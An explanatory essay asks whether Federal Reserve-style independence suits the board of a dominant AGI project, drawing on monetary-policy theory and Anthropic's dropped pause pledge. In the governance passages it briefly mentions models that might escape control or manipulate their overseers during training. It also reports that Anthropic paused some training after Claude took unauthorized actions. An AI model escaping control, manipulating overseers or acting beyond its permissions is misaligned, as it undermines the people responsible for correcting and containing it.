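# Where the central bank analogy breaks down for governing a dominant AGI project

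## What a central bank board decides and what an AGI project's board would decide

A central bank is the public institution that manages a country's money and steers its short-term interest rates. The people who run the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), are not elected, and most readers of the law have understood it to protect them from being fired over policy disagreements. They must still explain their decisions to Congress. Central banks are therefore the standard example of a powerful expert body that stays out of daily politics but answers to the public.

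Some writers on artificial intelligence want a board like the Fed's for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly all the work people do. If one project led the world in building AGI, a handful of people on its board might make decisions that affect everyone. Whether the Fed is a good model for such a board depends first on what each board would decide.

### Monetary policy and the people who make it

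A central bank uses monetary policy to influence the cost and availability of money and credit. The Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC* lists three tools: open market operations (buying and selling securities), the discount rate (what the Fed charges banks for loans) and reserve requirements (what banks must hold against deposits). The Fed uses these tools to move the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. Changes in that rate affect other interest rates and exchange rates, then the amount of credit, and eventually employment, output and prices. When prices are rising too fast, a higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less and inflation slows.

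Two overlapping groups make the Fed's monetary policy decisions. The Board of Governors controls the discount rate and reserve requirements. The president nominates its seven members and the Senate confirms them. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) controls open market operations, and it is the group people mean when they say the Fed has raised or cut rates. Its twelve voters are the seven governors, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and four of the other eleven regional Reserve Bank presidents, who rotate through one-year terms. The remaining presidents join the discussion but do not vote. The committee schedules eight two-day meetings a year and, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Introduction to the FOMC (Federal Open Market Committee)*, can meet more often if economic conditions require it.

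Congress set the committee's goals in 1977. The Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives* lists them as maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The committee chooses the means, which in practice is the interest rate it thinks will serve those goals. Much of the democratic case for central banks rests on this division, because elected politicians keep the larger choice. But Congress never put a number on "stable prices". The Fed defines them as 2% annual inflation, in a statement of its goals that dates from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026). Unelected officials therefore filled in part of the goal, though they did so in public and with a figure that anyone can check against the price statistics.

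Insulation means arrangements that keep officials from being pressed or dismissed over particular decisions. Most of the Fed's are in section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act, which the Federal Reserve publishes:

- Governors serve fourteen-year terms, staggered so that no more than one ends in any two-year period. A one-term president can expect to fill about two of the seven seats, unless members leave early.
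- The president may remove a governor only "for cause". Brookings' *Challenges to independence* gives the usual reading: serious misconduct in office, as opposed to a disagreement about policy.
- The Board pays its costs by a levy on the regional Reserve Banks, so it does not depend on Congress for money each year.
- Governors may not hold bank stock, and those who leave before the end of a full term may not work for a member bank for two years.

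Accountability is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. Here the devices are these:

- The Board must record the FOMC's votes on open market policy, with the reasons, and send Congress a copy in its annual report.
- The committee publishes minutes, which the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee* page already offered in 2008.
- The chair testifies at two sets of congressional hearings a year, under the U.S. Code's *Appearances before and reports to the Congress*.
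- Presidents and senators shape the Board over time through appointments, and the chair's own term lasts only four years.

These devices do much more to make officials explain their decisions than to impose consequences for them. Katz and Miran (2024), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, complain that Fed leaders may have to resign over improper personal trading but not over ruinous policy errors. They would shorten governors' terms and have members serve at will. The complaint is partly right, because a governor who votes badly for a decade keeps the seat, though a president can decline to give a failed chair another four years. Defenders of the Fed would answer that a power to punish bad policy could also be used to punish unpopular policy. The Fed's publication practices could also change. Kedia reports in *A Reform Roadmap for the Fed's Task Forces* (2026) that the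 new chairman, Kevin Warsh, has set up five task forces to review the Fed's core functions, including its communications.

### A dominant AGI project and its decisions

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI: an AI system, or a collection of them, that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. A dominant AGI project is a single company, state or international effort far enough ahead that its decisions largely determine how AGI arrives. One rough test of "far enough" is whether the project could stop for several months without a rival overtaking it. Forethought thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable when AI progress is very fast.

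A lead of that size could come about in more than one way. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines governments subsidising one firm, restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips and waiving antitrust law while it buys up those competitors. Forethought describes a treaty whose members ban frontier training (the training of the most advanced models) outside a shared project. When Bostrom wrote, no government or international organisation was publicly known to run a frontier AGI effort, and several companies were competing to build AGI.

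The comparison with the Fed works only if the project is dominant, since no one else issues dollars. If the board of one of several rival AI companies refuses to build a harmful product, a competitor can build it instead, a problem Bostrom notes for the version of his model with many firms. The board of a project with a long lead can decide whether the product gets built.

The fullest account of what a board would be asked to approve is by Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which assumes that the US government has brought AGI development into one project under its control. Together with the other designs it gives a list of six main decisions:

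- Starting a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Hastings-Woodhouse puts a checkpoint before the run begins, because a sufficiently capable model might escape control or manipulate its overseers before training is complete.
- Internal deployment, which is the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it, before or without public release. Outsiders could steal the model at this stage, or staff could misuse it.
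- Letting AI systems do AI research. The fear is that progress becomes too fast for people to monitor reliably.
- Public release, including who gets access and with what restrictions.
- Releasing or sharing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run a copy. Forethought would encrypt them and split them among the founding countries, two-thirds of which would have to agree to unlock them.
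- Military use. Bostrom mentions planning and logistics, drones, weapons research and cyber operations, and expects the host government to want full access to the best systems.

Some of these look like the FOMC's decisions. Whether a training run is safe enough to start is a technical judgment about means, at least if someone else has already decided how much risk building AGI is worth. Decisions about military use are different because they concern what the technology is for. So are decisions about alignment targets, which Forethought includes among its "major decisions". These targets are the basic aims and values that developers try to give a model, and a board that set them would be choosing goals on a scale that Congress never delegated to the Fed.

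Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board judge technical safety and leave strategy, including negotiations with adversaries, to the wider policy establishment. She concedes that the two cannot be separated cleanly, because worry about falling behind an adversary can change how much danger a board will tolerate, even if no member intends it to.

A legislature could still do what Congress did in 1977 and write the goal into law. Finding an equivalent of the 2% inflation target would be harder. Forethought's draft treaty aims at advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity", which nobody can measure. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the board set numerical limits on risk, and points to the US nuclear regulator's requirement that reactor designs keep the expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. But she also says that no well-established method exists for forecasting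 AI catastrophes, so a board could adopt such a limit and have no reliable way to tell whether it was meeting it.

### Who has used the comparison

There appear to be few direct comparisons between central banks and AGI projects. The clearest use of the Fed as a model is by Caputo (2024), a legal researcher at Oxford, and it concerns teams inside a company. His paper, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, begins with OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and most of the board left. Caputo concludes that board oversight is too weak alone and needs safety teams that the chief executive does not control. He bases the design of these teams on independent US agencies, such as the Fed and the Federal Trade Commission. He argues that a president in direct control of the Fed might overstimulate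 the economy before every election.

Caputo's case rests on how OpenAI worked at the time. A Preparedness Team studied dangerous capabilities in the company's models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to the leadership and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. They rotated every year and had no protection from removal. So the board, whose job was to check the chief executive, got its information from people he had picked. Caputo would protect the teams' members from removal, have the board ratify appointments, and set aside money for the teams that did not depend on the company's growth. He admits that this would slow the company down, that American courts have been turning against independent agencies, and that outside regulation would still be necessary.

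Caputo's proposal is sensible, but it copies only part of the Fed's design. The Fed's governors make decisions, whereas his protected staff mostly investigate and advise. The pressure he wants to block also comes from a chief executive and investors. Voters lose nothing when a company's safety team gets secure jobs, but they might lose a good deal if elected government had no power over the board of a dominant project. His argument does not extend to giving a board that kind of independence.

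Hastings-Woodhouse's project is closer to the Fed in form, because an act of Congress would give its board binding authority to approve or stop the project's main steps. Her precedents, however, are nuclear agencies, including the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It has at most five members, with no more than three from one party, and they need Senate confirmation and demonstrated expertise in nuclear safety. Because that board can only make recommendations, she uses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the precedent for binding powers. She also thinks it would be difficult to decide who counts as an expert, a problem that would affect a Fed-style board just as much. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic AI risk.

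Other designs are less like a central bank. Forethought models its design on Intelsat, the international consortium that built a shared system of communications satellites. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar had proposed the same precedent in 2025. Countries would buy equity in the project and vote in proportion to it. The United States would hold 52% and the other founding members 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries that agree to stop training frontier models, and the rest would be for sale. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States could supply alone, while major ones would need much wider consent. The governors on this board would represent states, so insulating them from their own governments would defeat the purpose.

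In Bostrom's proposal, the company's board answers to shareholders. The company sells shares around the world, including to governments that are rivals of its host country, and follows the host's safety rules. Bostrom does want to insulate the company's property, using legal devices and scattered data centres to deter any government from seizing the firm. One of his arguments also resembles the case for a central bank. He writes that regulation may be too slow for fast AI progress, so much will depend on the discretion of competent people in key positions.

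In the American policy debate in 2026, the model has mostly been a different financial institution, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and it oversees them under a federal agency's supervision. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar standards body for frontier AI. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports that the White House was reviewing a similar plan within days. Such a body would test several companies' models from outside and would not run a project.

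The same month, Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board and advises its leadership. The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, much as Fed governors may not own bank stock. But the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and unlike at the Fed, no president or senate has a part in it. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) notes that the trust can name only some of the directors, and that sceptics doubt such structures constrain companies much.

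### Four supposed differences

Critics of the Fed as a model can point to four differences, though each may be false or only half true. The first is that the FOMC faces much the same question eight times a year, while an AGI board would supposedly make a few decisions once each. But Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints would recur with every large model. The second is that a committee can undo a rate rise at a later meeting, whereas a mistake with AGI would supposedly be permanent. That is plausible for losing control of a system more capable than its overseers, but much less plausible for, say, a decision to let fifty engineers use a new model for a month.

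Another difference is that the Fed announces its decisions, while an AGI project would keep many of its own secret. Nguyen et al. observe that findings about a frontier model can themselves be national security assets, unlike the findings of a FINRA examination. How much of a decision has to stay secret, and for how long, is a separate question. The last claimed difference overstates how quickly a central bank learns whether it was right. The claim is that a central bank learns this soon, while an AGI board might learn it too late or never. Price statistics arrive every month, but an interest rate affects prices only through a long chain of other rates, credit and spending, and a monthly figure does not show which earlier decision caused it.

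## Keeping promises: why monetary policy is delegated, and whether the reason carries over

The main reason economists give for having a central bank set interest rates, rather than Congress or the president, is that elected politicians have trouble keeping a promise of low inflation, even when they are honest and competent. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a promise that is best to make today is no longer best to keep later. The board of a dominant AGI project might face the same problem if it promised to stop at some dangerous level of capability and the project then reached that level.

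### Time inconsistency

The idea comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) and helped win them the Nobel Prize in 2004. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams or levees there. Anyone who believed this would live elsewhere. But people can see that once a town stands on the plain, protecting it will be better than letting it flood. So they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a product, society would gain by letting every firm copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to do the research.

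The government in these examples makes the best choice it can at every stage and takes the future into account. The problem still arises, because people act now on what they expect the government to do later, and once they have acted, the government has no reason to honour those expectations. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this happens even in a society of identical households, whose interests do not conflict.

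### How the promise of low inflation fails

Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, developed Kydland and Prescott's inflation example into a full model, which a journal published in 1983. A simplified version needs two equations. Let p be inflation, and let e be the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages. Let y be the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its normal level. Then:

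y = a(p − e)

Only surprise inflation raises output. If prices rise faster than workers and firms expected, wages fixed in advance fall relative to prices, so firms hire more people. The parameter *a* measures the strength of this effect.

The central bank tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ½p² + ½L(y − k)²

The first term is the loss from inflation. In the second, k is the output gap the bank would like, and L is the weight it gives to output relative to inflation. Barro and Gordon, who use unemployment instead of output, explain that a sensible bank would want employment above its normal level because taxes and unemployment benefits keep it below its efficient level. They assume the bank wants what the public wants.

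Suppose the bank has discretion, meaning that it chooses inflation afresh each period and takes expectations as given. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to p equal to zero gives the bank's best choice:

p + La(a(p − e) − k) = 0

People understand the bank's position, so on average they expect what it will really do. Putting e = p removes the surprise and leaves:

p = Lak, and y = 0

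Economists call this excess inflation the inflation bias. With L = 0.5, a = 1 and k = 4, the economy gets 2% inflation and no extra output. The table shows the loss in four cases, using the same numbers.

| Inflation people expect | What the bank does | Inflation | Output gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Keeps its promise of zero | 0% | 0% | 4.0 |
| 0% | Breaks the promise | 1.33% | 1.33% | 2.7 |
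| 2% | Does what people expect | 2% | 0% | 6.0 |
| 2% | Delivers zero anyway | 0% | −2% | 9.0 |

The bank does best if people believe its promise and the bank then breaks it, but this works only until people adjust their expectations. Once they expect 1.33% inflation, the bank's best choice becomes 1.78%, and expected and actual inflation keep rising until they reach 2%. The bank can't fix this simply by deciding to keep its promise. If people expect 2% and the bank delivers zero, output falls two points below normal, which is the worst result of the four. The bank has to convince people that it will keep its promise before keeping it is worthwhile.

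Barro and Gordon conclude that everyone would gain from a rule that bound the bank in advance, leaving aside the cost of enforcing it. In a follow-up paper, they find that the bank's concern for its reputation can partly substitute for such a rule.

### The conservative central banker

Nobody can write a fixed rule that anticipates everything that might happen to an economy. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed instead that the government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, and then leave that person alone. In the equations, this means the banker has a smaller L than society. If society's L is 0.5 and the banker's is 0.1, inflation settles at 0.4% instead of 2%, and output is no lower. Society's loss, calculated with its own L, falls from 6 to about 4.1.

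The remedy leaves output less protected when something unexpected hits the economy. Suppose a jump in oil prices would cut output by 3% if the bank did nothing. A banker who shared society's L would let inflation rise by an extra percentage point to limit the fall in output to 2%. The banker with an L of 0.1 would let output fall by about 2.7%. Rogoff therefore wanted a banker who was more averse to inflation than the public but still cared about output.

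The appointment achieves little if the government can dismiss the banker as soon as low interest rates look attractive. The Fed's fourteen-year terms and protection from removal without cause give people reason to believe that the cautious banker will still be in office when caution becomes unpopular.

### Does independence lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers carried out the best-known test in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). They compared scores for the legal independence of central banks in 16 rich countries with economic results from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and more than 7% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Growth and unemployment had no clear relation to independence. The pattern fits the theory, which predicts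 that independence lowers inflation without a lasting loss of output.

But a correlation across 16 countries is weak evidence of cause. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have insisted on stable prices whatever their central bank's legal status. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron raised this kind of objection in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?* (1997). They studied about 60 countries from 1973 to 1994 and found that legal independence explained little of the differences in inflation once they allowed for other influences, such as openness to trade.

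Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 studies in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010), using meta-regression, a statistical method for explaining why studies of the same question get different answers. They found that studies reporting an effect were more likely to be published. After correcting for this publication bias, they still found that independence lowered inflation.

Thomas Drechsel studied one country over time instead of comparing countries. For *Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), he collected records of personal contacts between US presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. He used Richard Nixon's well-documented campaign for easier money in the early 1970s to separate pressure from ordinary conversation. He found that pressure raised prices persistently without increasing real economic activity, much as the two equations predict.

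On balance the evidence supports independence, though probably with a smaller effect than the 1993 comparison suggested. Economists needed decades of price statistics from dozens of countries to reach this conclusion. A dominant AGI project would be the only one of its kind, and it might make its most important decisions within a few years. The case for insulating its board on these grounds therefore depends on whether the theory of time inconsistency fits such a project.

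### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The closest thing to a test so far is a promise Anthropic made and then withdrew. In September 2023 the company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that later adopted similar frameworks.

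Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. The policy's explanation is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

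In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added three reasons:

- The company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Longer studies might have settled whether the risk was high, but more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
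- The political climate had turned against regulation, so the company could not count on governments to hold its competitors to the same standard.
- Some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. A report by RAND, a research institute, had found that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

This resembles time inconsistency in one respect. Anthropic had hoped the pledge would encourage other companies to adopt similar policies and make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and both happened to some degree. By 2026 the company had already received those benefits, while the drawbacks of a pause still lay ahead.

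Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives a different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea and that the company was correcting a design mistake. If so, Anthropic changed its mind because it had learned something. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company dropped a promise for that reason or because the promise had become inconvenient. Outsiders would have the same difficulty with a central bank that dropped its inflation target and announced that it now understood the economy better.

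Barro and Gordon's central bank wants what the public wants, and goes wrong only because it cannot bind itself. An AI company also has an ordinary conflict of interest, because it keeps much of the profit from carrying on while other people bear much of the risk. That conflict would remain even if the company kept every promise it made.

The pledge was never very firm. The first version had an exception for an "extreme emergency", and the second widened it to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Even before the change, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They prefer an honest statement of the company's limits to a commitment it would not follow, though they report that some people have lost trust in its promises. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more critical of the company but agrees that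 openly withdrawing a commitment is better than silently breaking it later.

Anthropic could withdraw the pledge because it had written the pledge itself. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four further versions between April and July 2026. Some of these revisions may well have been improvements, but others have little reason to rely on a promise that its maker can rewrite at any time.

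Under the old policy, the company would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable judgments. Central banks mostly avoid this problem. The Fed, for example, cannot escape a promise about inflation in this way, because other government agencies compile the price statistics. A project that promised to halt at a threshold would need someone else to decide whether it had reached that threshold.

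Transformer, an AI newsletter, prematurely titled its issue that week *The end of voluntary pauses*. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it trains and tests models. On 30 November, news came that Anthropic had taken the broader step of pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

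So a company without a binding pledge may still choose caution. These pauses are weaker evidence about what it would do if stopping meant losing its position to a rival, since a halt to general release need not halt training or internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for it. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include evaluators inside companies with access like that of employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Similarly, a law against building houses on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain would make the promise about levees unnecessary.

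### Whose beliefs matter

A central bank gains when people believe it is strict. Workers who expect low inflation accept smaller pay rises, and the bank can then deliver low inflation without a fall in output. A pledge to halt AI development has to influence rivals, whose response may instead defeat its purpose. Karnofsky believes some companies close behind the leaders would see a unilateral pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". If he is right, appointing unusually cautious people to the board could backfire, because the more certain a rival was that they would halt development, the more it could hope to gain by continuing.

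Congress can protect the board members from being dismissed by a president, but that does not solve this problem, because Congress cannot order a Chinese laboratory to stop when the board halts its own project. The Fed rarely has this problem, because it can keep American inflation low even when other central banks let theirs rise.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that restraint in the United States would nevertheless slow China down. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (use their outputs to train new models) and less advanced algorithms and models to steal. The argument is plausible as long as Chinese developers depend heavily on American work, but it is much less reassuring about a rival that could reach AGI through its own research.

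A developer with a long lead can more easily keep a promise to halt, because a delay is less likely to let a rival catch up. Under its revised policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

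For a dominant project, then, the collective action problem is a much weaker excuse for carrying on. But a board that wanted to carry on could persuade itself that a rival was catching up, and it would often have only poor evidence about a rival's secret work. Here too, someone outside the project would have to assess the rival's progress. That might be an intelligence agency, which would have its own reasons to exaggerate or play down a foreign threat.

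If the lead is long, the beliefs of the public and of other governments matter most. A government that trusted the project to stop might be less inclined to race against it or sabotage it. This benefit could be large, but it is hard to measure. A central bank can get some idea of whether people believe it by estimating expected inflation from surveys and the prices of inflation-protected bonds. There is no comparable measure of how far Beijing believes an American promise to halt.

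### Haste or delay

Rogoff's remedy also requires the government to know which mistake it is trying to prevent. In the standard model, politics pushes inflation up, so the government should appoint someone especially averse to inflation. A legislature choosing an AGI board would need to know whether politics was pushing the project to go too fast or too slowly.

There are good reasons to expect haste. A more capable model might bring military and economic advantages within a president's term, while the harm from rushing might come later. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the policy environment had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussions of safety had made little progress at the federal level. The company was defending its own change of policy, so it had an interest in giving this account. But Lifland and colleagues report that more than 1,000 employees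 of frontier AI companies signed an open letter that summer, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.

According to the argument that politics causes excessive delay, officials may wait too long to deploy a system because they fear blame. Voters will know whom to punish if the project deploys a system that kills people, but patients who die while it holds back a system that would have found a cure five years earlier will never know they could have been saved. A board chosen for its caution would make the delay worse. The loss could be very large if Amodei is right about how much AI could do for medicine and poverty.

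The evidence of 2026 suggests that haste is the greater danger in AI, but one serious accident could reverse the pressure within weeks. The direction of error has changed even in monetary policy. For much of the 2010s, the Fed's problem was inflation below its 2% target. Appointing someone for fourteen years to guard against one kind of error assumes that it will remain the main danger, and that assumption is riskier for AI than for inflation.

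A legislature could rely less on the temperament of board members by writing rules that others can check. Lifland and colleagues propose several. One would require companies to devote, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to running models for outside users and 25% to safety research that they publish. Another would make companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after training a model before using it to automate AI research. Outside auditors could check the computing shares without judging how dangerous a model was. Such rules are crude and could slow harmless work as well as dangerous work.

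Lifland and colleagues would ideally cap risk, such as with a 1% monthly limit on the chance of an existential catastrophe, and have outside experts assess each company. They admit that such assessments are subjective, which makes the system more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. The case for an insulated board is also strongest for a risk cap, because someone would have to judge whether a company was under the limit while powerful people wanted a particular answer.

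## Repetition: judging a board by its track record

A legislature that cannot write a rule for every case can still judge a board by the results of its decisions and penalize or replace its members if those results are bad. This after-the-fact accountability suits officials who repeatedly make the same kind of decision, as the FOMC does at its eight scheduled meetings a year. An AGI board might also make decisions often, but outsiders would learn much less from its record.

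### Keeping the job

A Fed chair presides over 32 scheduled meetings, all with recorded votes, before the president decides whether to nominate the chair for another term. The presidents of the regional Reserve Banks serve five-year terms, which their banks' directors and the Board of Governors can renew. Reappointment puts less pressure on a governor who serves a full fourteen-year term, because the law does not allow a second.

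*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) models how this kind of control affects elected politicians, though much of the argument applies to anyone who wants to keep a job. Voters in the model ignore campaign promises, because nothing obliges a politician to keep them. They re-elect the incumbent if they have done well enough during the term to pass some threshold. They cannot see the incumbent's effort directly, only effort multiplied by luck, meaning everything outside the incumbent's control.

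Suppose the threshold is 10. An incumbent whose luck is 5 needs an effort of 2 and makes no more. An incumbent whose luck is 0.5 needs an effort of 20. If the job isn't worth that much, the incumbent makes no effort and enjoys the office for the rest of the term. Voters therefore do badly if they ask for too much or too little. Ferejohn thought the best threshold would stay the same from one term to the next. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a flaw in his solution and showed that voters get more effort early on if they start strict and become more lenient.

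Ferejohn also found that voters lose much of their control if each judges the incumbent by their own interests, because the incumbent can play them off against one another. Voters need a shared measure, such as the state of the whole economy. The Fed's critics can at least argue over the same inflation and unemployment figures. An AGI board might face generals who cared about military capability, a treasury that cared about revenue and a safety agency that cared about accidents, and it could keep its position by pleasing whichever was strongest. They could all agree that the board should not cause a catastrophe, but that standard is too low to encourage much effort, because even a careless board would meet it nearly every time.

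### Keeping a reputation

A central bank can suffer for breaking a promise even if nobody loses a job, because people will expect higher inflation afterwards. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, asked when this is enough to keep the bank honest. Let p again be inflation and e the inflation people expected. A simple version of their loss function is:

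loss = ½p² − b(p − e)

The second term is the benefit from surprise inflation. If b is 2, a bank that is free to choose will pick 2% inflation whatever people expect. If people expect zero, the bank's loss is 0 if it keeps its promise and −2 if it chooses 2%, so it gains 2 by cheating. In the next period people expect 2%, the bank delivers 2%, and its loss is 2 instead of 0. Barro and Gordon call the immediate gain the temptation and the later loss the enforcement.

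The bank cares somewhat less about the next period than about this one. If it multiplies next period's loss by a discount factor q, which is less than 1, the enforcement is only 2q, and the bank will cheat on a promise of zero inflation. A promise of slightly higher inflation is easier to keep, because cheating on it gains less. The lowest inflation rate that the bank can credibly promise is:

p = b(1 − q)/(1 + q)

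This comes to about 0.1% if q is 0.9 and about 0.7% if q is 0.5. A bank that gave no weight to the future would be back at 2%. These figures assume that people trust the bank again after one period. If people stayed suspicious for longer, the bank would have more to lose.

The argument fails if everyone knows which period will be the last. The bank will cheat in that period because it has no reputation left to protect, and people will expect it to. Its conduct in the period before cannot change that expectation, so it will cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain ending weakens the argument less, because it works like a lower discount factor. If each period has a one in five chance of being the last, a q of 0.9 becomes 0.72, and the lowest credible inflation rate rises from about 0.1% to 0.3%.

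*Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1985) rescued part of the argument by assuming that people are unsure what kind of government they face. *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Barro, 1986) has a similar model, in which some policymakers have committed to zero inflation, others have not, and the public cannot tell them apart. An uncommitted policymaker therefore has a reason to imitate a committed one for a while. The table applies Barro's formulas to a ten-period term, with a 10% discount rate and a public that initially sees a 10% chance that the policymaker is committed. It shows what happens as long as inflation stays at zero.

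| Period | Public's estimate that the policymaker is committed | Chance that an uncommitted policymaker keeps inflation at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 10% | 100% |
| 7 | 10% | 56% |
| 8 | 17% | 46% |
| 9 | 30% | 35% |
| 10 | 55% | 0% |

After six clean periods, the public knows no more about the policymaker than it did at the start, because a committed and an uncommitted policymaker would have behaved the same way. People learn from a clean record only once an uncommitted policymaker might have spoiled it. In Barro's model, even then they do not expect lower inflation. Each clean period makes them trust the policymaker more, but they also know that an uncommitted one is increasingly likely to cheat, and the two effects cancel out. A committed policymaker therefore keeps delivering less inflation than people expect, which reduces output. Backus and Driffill use this kind of reasoning to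 explain why trying to bring down inflation can cause a recession.

Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, thinks the results about the last period are possibly the least reliable part of these models. If the public discovered that one Fed chair had only pretended to be committed, it would probably trust the next one less, and a departing chair who cared about the country would take this into account. His more general complaint is that models of reputation often have many possible outcomes, good and bad, and economists have no convincing account of why the public would settle on a good one.

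The history of US inflation offers some support for the idea of reputation. King and Lu (2022), in *Evolving Reputation for Commitment*, built a model in which the public gradually learns what kind of policymaker it has, and estimated the public's beliefs from professional forecasts. Inflation before 1981 fitted the best policy for a policymaker who could not commit, and afterwards it fitted the best policy for one who could. The theory predicts this pattern, but the fit doesn't prove that reputation caused the change.

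Rogoff's reassurance about the last period is much weaker for an AGI project. The Fed will need people's trust for as long as they use dollars, so a chair always has a successor to consider. An AGI project might build a system so powerful that nobody outside could punish its owners afterwards, or a system that nobody could control. If the board expected either outcome, it could foresee a last round. Members who cared about their reputations or the rest of humanity might still behave well, but the fear of losing their seats would give them little reason to.

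Rogoff describes work by John Vickers in which a policymaker who really dislikes inflation proves it by pushing prices down for a time, a sacrifice that a pretender would not make. A board could make a similar sacrifice by refusing to deploy a system that its government badly wanted. Observers might learn more about the board from one such refusal than from many approvals that happened to turn out well.

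### How long a record has to be

Suppose a government has appointed either a better board or a worse one, and at first thinks the two equally likely. It wants a record that would be 20 times as likely under the better board as under the worse one, which would make it about 95% sure that it had appointed the better board.

Suppose the better of two central bank boards hits its inflation target on average and the worse one misses by 1 percentage point, always in the same direction. Luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the better board is in charge, each independent observation typically multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.65. Starting from even odds, six observations would bring the odds to 20 to 1, which would take six years at one observation a year. A chair's four-year term would give odds of about 7 to 1, which is useful evidence when the president must decide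 on reappointment.

These figures are typical, and the six observations would make the worse board look better about one time in nine. An oil shock can also affect inflation in consecutive years, so the yearly observations are not independent. If the noise were twice as large, the government would need about 24 observations. But the country can usually wait, because although a board that misses its target by a point for several years does harm, a later board can bring inflation back down.

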